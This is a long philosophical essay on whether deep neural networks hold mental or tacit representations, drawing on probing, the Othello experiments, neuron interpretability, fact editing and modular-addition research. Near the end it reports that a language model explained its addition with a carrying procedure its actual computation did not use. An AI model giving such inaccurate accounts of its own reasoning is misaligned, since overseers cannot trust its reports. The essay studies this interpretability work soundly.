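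Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, agrees that the distinction applies to the ways we describe the mind, but applies it to single statements first and to explanations only as a result. Dänzer also separates thin readings of the distinction from thick ones, which include a theory of how personal descriptions relate to subpersonal ones. John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, for example, hold that everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and reasons are independent of computational psychology and cannot be reduced to it. Dennett rejected ascribing beliefs and inferences to parts of the brain in 1969 but endorsed it by 1978. Dänzer nevertheless thinks that Dennett's distinction was thin all along.

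On a thin reading, "subpersonal" describes a kind of explanation, so we cannot infer whether a deep network's states are mental from its lack of a personal explanation. To argue that they are not mental, we need a thick reading or a further premise about what persons contribute.

Rupert doubts that there is a personal level. Philosophers who believe in one often say that I see the tree and my visual cortex doesn't. Rupert answers that nobody concludes that height belongs to a separate level of reality because a person has a height and the person's arm doesn't. Vision scientists keep track of which participant produced which data, but Rupert has found no case in which cognitive scientists gave up a better model because it conflicted with what philosophers say about the personal level. If Rupert is right, the lack of a personal level can't distinguish networks from people, because people have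 no such level either.

### Does a subpersonal state need a person?

Suppose that Rupert is wrong, and that persons do matter. One can then argue against mental representation in networks like this:

1. Many processes in a person's body, such as digestion, are not mental, even though we can explain them by what their parts do.
2. The early stages of vision are mental, unlike digestion, because they contribute to what a person sees, thinks and does for reasons.
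3. A deep network is not a person or a part of one.
4. So nothing in the network makes such a contribution.
5. So nothing in the network is mental.

The argument allows the network to have representations, but some philosophers would deny even this. Rupert describes a view on which only personal states, such as beliefs, can represent or misrepresent the world, while subpersonal states merely detect things, as a dashboard warning light does. On that view, the early stages of human vision don't represent anything either, which rules out most of the representations that vision scientists talk about.

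The main objection is that subpersonal explanations never mention the person. A simple way to find an edge is to compare the brightness of neighbouring points. If four points in a row have a brightness of 9, 9, 2 and 2, the differences are 0, 7 and 0, so there is an edge in the middle. We can describe this procedure, and what its steps represent, without mentioning a person, and the description would fit a camera just as well. Drayson points out that such explanations work for both biological and non-biological systems. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson adds that subpersonal theories ascribe contents to things like symbols or clusters of patterns in a space of possible states, without expecting them to meet the standards of rationality that we apply to people. Deep networks have clusters of patterns too. If the explanation and the contents are the same in both cases, it is hard to see why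 only the human case should be mental.

However, the same method also explains how a cow digests grass and how a car injects fuel, and neither is mental, so a process isn't mental just because it can be explained this way. A subpersonal explanation may not mention the person, but it usually explains something the person can do. Edge detection interests psychologists because it helps explain how someone sees. A defender of the argument can say that if nobody sees, edge detection is just image processing. The objection is therefore better support for the claim that networks have representations, as people do, than for the claim that those representations are mental.

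Step 2 also raises a difficulty in people. Someone who presses a button 24 milliseconds sooner because of a hidden number is not obviously acting for a reason. Phillips has argued that such effects may be too much like reflexes to count as perception by the person. If so, either the hidden number produced no mental state or a state can be mental without being the person's. Behavior in the artificial grammar experiments is less like a reflex. In a 1995 experiment that Dienes and Perner cite, people who had learned two grammars could choose which to apply, although they were unaware of the knowledge they were using.

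### An ant that runs to the wrong place

Simple animals are a useful test because they are not persons in any demanding sense. A desert ant searches for food along a winding path and then runs straight home. If it finds food 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest, it turns roughly south-west and runs 50 metres. The ant keeps track of its position by combining the directions and distances it has travelled. If an experimenter carries it 20 metres east of the food before it sets off, it still runs in the same direction for the same distance, and then searches for the nest 20 metres too far east.

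The ant has an internal state that represents the way home, guides its run, and is wrong when someone moves the ant. No one expects an ant to give reasons or holds it responsible for getting lost. Whether ants are conscious is an open question, but let us suppose, as we did for networks, that they are not. If the ant's state is still mental, then a mental state needs neither consciousness nor a person, and step 2 of the argument is wrong. If it is not mental, then when a person crosses a dark room by keeping track of their position in the same way, their state is mental only because of what else goes on in them.

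A defender could replace "person" with "individual". Tyler Burge, whom Rupert criticises on this point, holds that only individuals perceive, and that perceptual states belong to the individual and not just to its visual system. An ant is an individual, with a life that goes better if it finds its nest, and one might deny that a deep network is an individual in this sense. But plants are individuals too, and a plant's internal clock serves the whole plant. If serving an individual organism is enough to make a representation mental, plants have mental representations, whereas if a person is required, ants have none. To include ants but exclude plants and deep networks, a defender needs a requirement stricter than being an individual organism but weaker than being a person.

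### In the system and for the system

Steiner draws a contrast that might supply this requirement. A representation can be *in* a system without being *for* the system. It is in the system if some physical structure carries its content, and for the system only if the system explicitly knows that content. In implicit learning, for example, Steiner thinks something in the brain probably carries the content explicitly, but the person knows it only implicitly or tacitly.

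Steiner mentions conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control as signs of explicit knowledge. In the toy network with a noisy picture, h1 and h2 differ, but nothing the network does depends on the difference, so it is not a difference for the network. A language model can report many of its contents and use them to solve a problem, so it shows at least one of Steiner's signs and something like another. Its know-how is a mixed case, because a model that can switch from English to French on request controls which grammar it applies, rather like the people who had learned two artificial grammars, even if it consults no statement of either grammar.

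If a representation is for a system only when someone is there to experience something, then a network without consciousness has no such representations, however flexibly it uses its states. But this objection depends entirely on the network's lack of consciousness, so the absence of a person is not a separate reason to deny that networks have mental representations.

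## Experiments on what activations stand for

A language model computes thousands of activations for every word it processes. To find out whether any of them stand for something, researchers first try to read a property off the activations. They then check that this was not trivially easy. Finally, they change the activations to see whether the network uses them.

### Training a probe

Suppose a chest in a story holds only a key, and somebody takes the key. The proposition "the chest is empty" is then true, even if it doesn't appear in the text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes meant to classify such propositions as true, false or not yet settled at each point in a text, using only the activations of a language model that has processed the text up to that point.

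*Conditional probing* (2021) describes the general procedure. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations from one layer, and label each input with the property they are studying. They choose a family of probes, such as all weighted sums of the activations. They use part of the data to find the probe in that family that best predicts the labels, then score it on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

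The simplest probe is a direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a network with three units, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the input is about cats. To score a new input against this cat direction, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. Activations of (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) score 0.55, and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08. The second unit is very active both times but doesn't affect the score, because its weight in the cat direction is zero.

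As Baker and colleagues note, using a linear probe like this one involves an assumption about which formats the system could use. The assumption is reasonable for deep networks because each unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum. A linear probe therefore detects roughly what a single later unit could detect.

### Why decodability is cheap

In the toy network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, the hidden unit h1 is on when at least one input is on, and the hidden unit h2 is on when both are. A linear probe on h1 and h2 can recover the network's output, h1 − h2. It can also recover the number of inputs that are on, h1 + h2, although the network doesn't use that number.

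A more powerful probe, with hidden units of its own, can find the answer even in the raw inputs by learning to do what the toy network does. It would then score perfectly before the network had processed the inputs.

Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose we replace the hidden layer with 200 units and pick each unit's two weights and bias at random between −1 and 1. On average, one unit in 24 behaves exactly like h1, and one in 48 exactly like h2. The layer will almost certainly contain at least one of each, so the probe can subtract one from the other to detect, without error, whether exactly one input is on.

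### Controls

One control is to train the same probe on the network as it was before training. If the probe does just as well there, its success is not evidence that the network learned to represent the property.

*Conditional probing* instead measures how much better a probe does with a baseline and the activations together than with the baseline alone. Suppose the baseline is the toy network's two inputs, and the probe has to classify whether exactly one of them is on. A linear probe on the inputs can be right in at most three of the four cases. With h1 and h2 added, it can be right in all four. A probe with its own hidden units gains nothing from h1 and h2, because it can already compute the answer from the inputs. So the hidden layer adds no new information about the inputs, but puts the existing information into a more usable format.

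As another control, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 giving every word an arbitrary label and training the same probe to predict it. A probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned real parts of speech, so much of its success with the real labels could have come from memorising. Linear probes did much worse on the arbitrary labels, so their success with parts of speech was more informative.

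### Changing what the probe found

A probe can pass all of these controls and still have found something that the network doesn't use, such as the activity of a hidden unit with no connection to the output. To rule this out, researchers intervene on the activations, for example by subtracting the part that lies along the probe's direction to erase the property. In the three-unit example, this turns (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) into about (0.02, 0.9, −0.05), which scores zero for cats and leaves the second unit unchanged. If the network then does worse at tasks involving cats, and erasing a random direction has no such effect, it was probably using the cat direction.

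Researchers can also replace the original value with a different one and check whether the network behaves as if the new value were true. This is more informative than erasing the value, because damage alone can make a network do worse but seldom produces the particular wrong answers that a false belief would. Both methods can mislead if they push activations to values that never occur in normal use.

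### Harding's conditions

Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned these methods into conditions for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates the first two as requiring that the pattern carry information about the property and that the system use this information to perform some task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property.

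| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts the property from the activations better than it does from a suitable baseline |
| Use | Erasing the information from the activations makes the system worse at the task |
| Misrepresentation | Changing the activations so that they indicate the wrong value makes the system behave as if that value were the true one |

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions much like information and use but objects to tying them to a particular task, because that makes claims about representation less general and less explanatory. It rejects the misrepresentation condition. Harding includes this condition because he thinks representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still be reliable within some range of tasks. For example, a schematic map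 of an underground railway shows nearly all the distances incorrectly, but passengers can still use it to reach their stations.

The map shows that misrepresentation need not lead to failure, but not that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it. We can call the map inaccurate only because it can be wrong. The possibility of error separates representation from correlation, so there is good reason to keep requiring that a representation can be wrong, even if misrepresentation on its own explains little.

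### A network trained on Othello games

The best-known experiment of this kind used a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and these colours keep changing.

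Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in "Emergent World Representations", trained an eight-layer GPT-style network to predict the next move in a game. The training data were lists of moves, each recorded only as a square, with no description of the board, the colours or the rules. They trained one version on about 140,000 games between human players and another on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

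The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this result. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested the network on such games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares when trained on the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when trained on an untrained network, so the low error rate wasn't due to the probes alone.

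The researchers intervened by choosing a position and a square, then adjusting the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked just as well for boards that could never arise in a real game, and so could not have appeared in the network's training data.

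### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling, because later layers would have trouble using information that a weighted sum cannot extract. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained it later in 2023. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers. The network predicts moves for both players, so its predictions depend on who owns each disc rather than on the disc's colour.

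The toy network shows why colour was so hard for linear probes to read. A disc is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or it is White's turn, but not both. Reading colour is therefore the same task as the toy network's, which no single weighted sum can perform. The earlier probes succeeded because their hidden units could combine whose disc it was with whose turn it was. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc just by pushing the activations along the direction for "mine" or "yours", which worked at least as well as the earlier intervention.

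Li and colleagues were right that the network kept track of the board, but their labels did not match how it did so, and a probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to label.

Later work has partly confirmed and partly complicated this result. Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board in much the same way. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network treats two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same position. A network trained on random games mostly passed, but one trained on human games did not, although nearly all of its moves were legal. Other researchers reported in 2024 that an Othello network worked out the board using many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of it. The evidence from the interventions still stands, but a network can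 have activations for the state of each square without having a single neat procedure for updating them.

### Does it represent a board?

The Othello network meets Harding's information condition, though not a very strict version. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if that is certain given the state. A probe that is wrong about 1 square in 60 does not show such certainty. But the activations clearly carry information about the board on looser notions, which require only that the state make some things more probable. A looser notion also suits representation better, since a state that is never wrong cannot misrepresent anything.

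The network also meets the use condition, because changing the activations changes the moves it predicts. Misrepresentation is less straightforward. After an intervention, the network predicts moves that suit a board different from the one in the game, as Harding's test requires. But the researchers inserted the false value, so one might call this sabotage rather than error. More natural evidence would come from games with unaltered activations, if the probe decoded the wrong owner for a disc and the network then predicted a move that would be legal only if the disc had that owner.

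The activations may instead be about the list of moves, with the board only our way of describing it. The list determines the state of the board, so "this disc is mine" is equivalent to some very complicated statement about the list. The random games give a reason to prefer the board. The program that produced them kept track of a board and used it to choose legal moves, so states of that board helped to cause the lists that shaped the weights. On a theory like Shea's, where content depends on what explains a state's success, the state of the board is a good candidate because it explains why the predictions are legal far more briefly than the equivalent statement about the list would.

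### Explicit, though nobody wrote it in

The Othello activations are candidates for explicit representation because they occur at a particular moment, change when the board changes, and serve as input to later layers. In this respect they are more like the carried digits in a calculator than like its adding circuit. The network learned to represent "this disc is mine" without a programmer entering it, but that does not make the representation tacit in Dennett's sense, which concerns how a system has its know-how, whatever the origin. The activations that represent the chest as empty in the story are also candidates for explicit representation, as is any other feature that is active while a network processes an input.

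Any tacit know-how in the Othello network would be whatever computes the board from the list of moves, and a legal move from the board. Probes on activations don't identify it. A probe could recover the owner of every disc perfectly without showing how the network computed this, or whether anything in the network corresponds to the rule about trapping discs. But the experiments do help the case for tacit representation indirectly, because Dretske allows a tacit belief only where it connects states that already represent something, and the Othello network seems to have such states.

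On Steiner's definition, such activations are explicit only if different contents have different vehicles, though these may share some units.

### Five concepts in two units

Researchers who study language models usually call the models' hidden units neurons. For several years, most of these researchers believed that a typical neuron responded to unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for people to study.

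The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that encode five concepts. We can plot the two neurons' activations as a point on a plane and space the five directions 72 degrees apart. When one concept is active with a strength of 1, a probe along its direction reads 1, probes along the two neighbouring directions read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. If we count a concept as present when its probe reads above 0.5, all five probes are right. But both neurons respond to several of the concepts, so neither makes sense on its own.

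The arrangement fails when certain concepts occur together. If the first and third are both active, their readings each fall to 0.19, and the reading for the second, which lies between them, rises to 0.62. Even without a researcher's interference, the network would register the second concept, which is absent, and miss the other two. Superposition is therefore useful only for concepts that rarely occur together.

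All five concepts share the same two neurons, which is also awkward for Steiner's definition. One could reply that the vehicles are distinct patterns of activation rather than sets of neurons, but two such patterns can't occur side by side in the same neurons the way two words can on a page.

Researchers tried to recover the concepts by training sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a very long list. The results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different lists from the same model, and a direction that seemed to stand for God might also be active for any vaguely religious passage or for text with no apparent connection to God. In control tests, sparse autoencoders built for networks with random weights scored about as well on several common measures as those built for trained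 networks.

### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the cat-and-car neuron. He now says it responds to a V shape that a cat's face and the front of a car share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision to Cammarata's essay adds that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

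This is the disjunction problem again, with "V shape" and "cat or car" as the rival contents. "V shape" has the advantage of predicting how the neuron will respond to pool tables and bullet trains. But a vague enough concept can cover almost any collection of inputs, so we have to test whether the description predicts new cases.

The two explanations also predict different results when a network has fewer neurons. If networks save space through superposition, a smaller one should combine more unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an improved Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found nearly all of them readable throughout. In the smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. He thinks that neurons which seem to mix concepts usually started with one concept and extended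 to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but they were studying a different model and used a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata has re-examined 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports an objection from Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google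 DeepMind, that Cammarata's essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how one defines this.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the claim easier to test. The researchers used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. These results bear on both the information neurons carry and the model's use of it, and they don't depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as a single concept. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are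 polysemantic.

### What a neuron contributes

Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons in a language model affect later layers, as well as what activates them. A neuron affects later layers by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that all the layers share. What it adds can therefore vary only in strength and sign.

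One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

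Whether the neuron mixes contents may depend on the theory of content. In Neander's version of teleosemantics, content depends on what activates the neuron, which suggests a mixture of computing and scripture. In Millikan's, it depends on what later mechanisms need from the neuron, which seems to be only "John".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour by adding to its activations the same lists of numbers that its neurons add. This worked about as well as methods that require extra training, which is further evidence that later layers use what neurons contribute.

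A network that represents concepts separately may still not store beliefs separately. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons stand for concepts related to the fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had argued in 1990, based on a small network, that such systems store no belief separately. The new results count against extending that claim to concepts, but the claim may still hold for many facts.

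The number of neurons in use is also large. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even someone who understood each of these neurons could find it hard to say what they represent together.

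Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) still hold the older view, treating neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as a key barrier to understanding language models. By contrast, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers need no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features to trace how a model produces an output. The evidence now favours the view that many concepts in language models have their own vehicles, but how many depends on what counts as one concept.

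### Fractured and entangled representations

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raised a different worry, that a network can give the right outputs while being badly organised inside. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose their favourites among pictures drawn by slightly altered networks. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

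The networks produced almost identical images, but their internal representations differed. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing a single weight might open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the image in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places, for example once for each half of a symmetrical face, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They suggest that large networks may have the same faults.

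That extrapolates a long way from networks that each learned one picture. Separating the mouth from the eyes doesn't help a network draw one skull, but a language model has to use the same concepts in many combinations. The 2026 findings on neurons are also evidence against widespread entanglement.

These experiments are much weaker evidence against fracture, because every fragment could be perfectly readable. In a third version of the toy network, one hidden unit is on when only x1 is on, the other is on when only x2 is on, and the output is on if either hidden unit is on. Each hidden unit has one clear job, so checking the neurons one by one would reveal no problem. But the network handles "exactly one input is on" as two separate cases, and if we switch off one hidden unit, it still gets the other case right. It therefore lacks the single state that Davies requires for tacit knowledge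 of a rule.

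## Experiments on what networks know how to do

Different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine raised this as a problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. If speakers can't state the rules, it is hard to see what could make one set the one they follow when another fits equally well. Gareth Evans answered that the difference could lie in what causes their behaviour, and Martin Davies developed this answer into a test for tacit knowledge.

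### A hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "Ann sleeps". One theory of the language has 100 rules, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another derives the same meanings from 21 rules, one for each word and one for combining them.

Now imagine two systems that understand the language equally well. One has a separate internal link from each sentence to its meaning. The other has a state for each word, and relies on its state for "Ann" whenever a sentence contains that name. Their answers match until something changes:

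| Change | Separate link for each sentence | Shared state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| One link or state breaks | The system loses one sentence | The system loses all ten sentences that contain the word |
| "Ann" comes to name someone else | Ten links have to change | One state has to change |
| The language gains an eleventh name | The system needs ten new links | One new state is enough for ten new sentences |

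Both systems conform to the rule for "Ann", but by Davies's test only the one with shared states tacitly knows it. That system passes because a single state, which Davies calls a causal common factor, causes all ten transitions that the rule describes.

The common factor also has to be specific. A battery that powers the whole system is a cause of all ten transitions, but it is also a cause of the other 90, so it doesn't explain why sentences about Ann get the meanings they do. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, by Céline Budding, a causal common factor should be involved in every transition of the relevant kind and in no others.

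Davies also requires that the system's inputs and outputs have a "semantic description", that is, that they represent something, which rules out Ramsey's rocks and vases. Dretske has a similar requirement for the states that a tacit belief connects.

### Why Davies expected networks to fail

Davies's remaining condition, "syntactic structure", concerns the physical properties of inputs rather than grammar. Inputs whose meanings have something in common must also share a physical property, and that property must determine what the inputs cause. In Evans's language, every sentence about Ann contains the same word, which can trigger the same state each time.

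Davies doubted that networks would meet this condition, because a network's pattern of activation for a word can vary with the context. Suppose "coffee" turns on units 1 and 2 in a sentence about drinking, units 2 and 3 in one about a cup, and units 1 and 3 in one about beans. Any two of these patterns share a unit, but no unit is on in all three. The network would then use a different set of connections in each context to get from "coffee" to its consequences, and it would have no causal common factor for coffee.

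This objection is weaker than it looks, because the next layer can contain a single unit that responds to coffee in all three contexts. A unit that computes step(u1 + u2 + u3 − 1.5) does this, since it is on whenever at least two of the three units are on, and later layers can depend on it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network contains such a unit, or a direction that does the same job.

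Budding argues that language models can pass the test if we relax the condition on syntactic structure. Under the relaxed condition, the network must place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of possible activations, so that the same mechanism can process them, but the inputs need not share an identical property. The embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, helps by giving similar lists to words with similar meanings.

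The relaxation matters most for paraphrases, since a language model starts with the same list of numbers for "coffee" in every sentence. Inputs that are close together can share a mechanism, but they may not. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in" differ by one word, and a good model must treat them very differently. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm directly that similar inputs go through the same mechanism, and relies instead on experiments that change the mechanism.

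### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues carried out the main experiments in 2022. They gave a language model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the feedforward parts of the middle layers, which process each word's activations separately.

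Meng and colleagues suggested that these parts work like a memory. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" act as a key, and the weights turn the key into a value, a pattern that reflects what the model has learned about the tower. They therefore calculated a small change to the weights that would give the same key a different value. After they edited the weights to place the tower in Berlin, the model generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

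A much smaller memory shows how such an edit can spread. Let a key consist of three numbers, k1, k2 and k3, and let the weights turn it into a score for each city:

- Paris = k1 + k3
- Berlin = k2

The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0, 0), so Paris has the highest score. To move the tower to Berlin, we transfer the weight on k1 from Paris to Berlin. The score for Paris is now k3, and the score for Berlin is k1 + k2.

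| Prompt | Key | Scores before (Paris, Berlin) | Scores after (Paris, Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Eiffel Tower, reworded | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 |
| Brandenburg Gate | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The edit also changes the answer to the reworded prompt, because that prompt's key is close to the original. The answer for the Brandenburg Gate stays the same. But the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit changes the answer for the Louvre to Berlin as well.

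Meng and colleagues measured both effects in the real model. Budding reports that their edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. We would expect roughly this if the model had a causal common factor for each fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes from an early language model.

### Editing in the wrong place

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the layers causal tracing picked out. Knowing where tracing located a fact did not help predict where an edit would succeed. Budding concludes that tracing may not reliably find causal common factors, and that a fact may be spread over several layers.

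An edit that carries over to paraphrases shows that researchers can add a shared cause for the network's answers, but not that the network already had one. Suppose a network has memorised three ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is, with a separate link from each to "Paris". An edit in a later layer could make "Berlin" much more likely whenever the tower comes up. All three answers would then change, just as they would if the network had used a single link from the start.

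Removing a component is a better test. If switching off one component made the model lose the tower's location in every wording, and nothing else, that component would be a causal common factor. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which suggests that such components are seldom small. Davies does not require them to be small, but a component made up of many neurons is more likely to be involved in other facts too, in which case it would not be specific to the tower's location.

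Even a clear success would not show whether the knowledge is tacit in Dennett's sense, because a memory that retrieves values by key resembles the calculator with a stored table. By Davies's test, though, a retrieved fact is tacit knowledge as long as one state is responsible for all the relevant answers.

Budding separates two further senses of "tacit". In one, knowledge is tacit if researchers need special tools and a lot of interpretation to find it. In the other, it is tacit only if nobody could, even in principle, describe in meaningful terms what the structures responsible for it represent. Neither sense matches Dennett's, since an engineer can easily find and describe a calculator's adding circuit.

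### Addition on a circle

Skills are a better place than facts to look for know-how that a network never retrieves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network they had trained does addition modulo 113, in which numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums.

The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, while getting nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right. By then, it had a method that works like adding hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which points the same way as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

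The network did not store angles as such. It represented each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then combined these as two identities from school trigonometry require:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5 on the clock, these give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. To choose an answer, the method scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, and 3 scores 0.87.

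With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network instead used several circles at once, and a step of 1 turned the angle by a different amount on each. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, on which a step of 1 was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the smallest angle (1/113 of a full turn). If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2. Removing any one of the five made the network's predictions worse, but removing the components for other circles did not.

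This network closely resembles Dennett's calculator. Its cosines and sines are explicit interim results, like carried digits, but no weight or unit explicitly encodes the trigonometric identities or any particular addition fact. The network also passes Davies's test about as clearly as a network could, because every sum depends on the same five circles. The toy network failed that test because it had a separate hidden unit for each case.

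The same network, at two stages of training, is also a real version of Evans's two systems. It gave the same answers to the training sums after memorising them as it did after finding the general method, but it tacitly knew the rule only at the later stage. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues have since found that similar networks with a slightly different design can solve the task by another method, so we could not tell how a network gets its answers even if it got all 12,769 sums right.

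### 36 plus 59

Large language models learn arithmetic from text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found features working along two parallel routes. One route estimated the sum at about 92, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other computed the last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

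When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of these steps in its computation. The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add, so the procedure it describes is different from the one it uses.

This makes Haiku a mixture of Dennett's two calculators. The features for last digits, which the researchers call "lookup table" features, work like entries in a table. We can't infer from what the model does with 6 and 9 what it will do with 7 and 8. The feature for 6 and 9 is relevant to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If it failed, we would expect errors in 36 + 59 and 26 + 19 but not in 36 + 58. A fault in a carrying circuit would cause errors in all three, since each involves a carry.

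The feature also helps determine the last digit of the model's prediction in quite different kinds of text. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and should last 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in 1960, where the model has to predict the volume's year, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 made the model predict 1998 instead.

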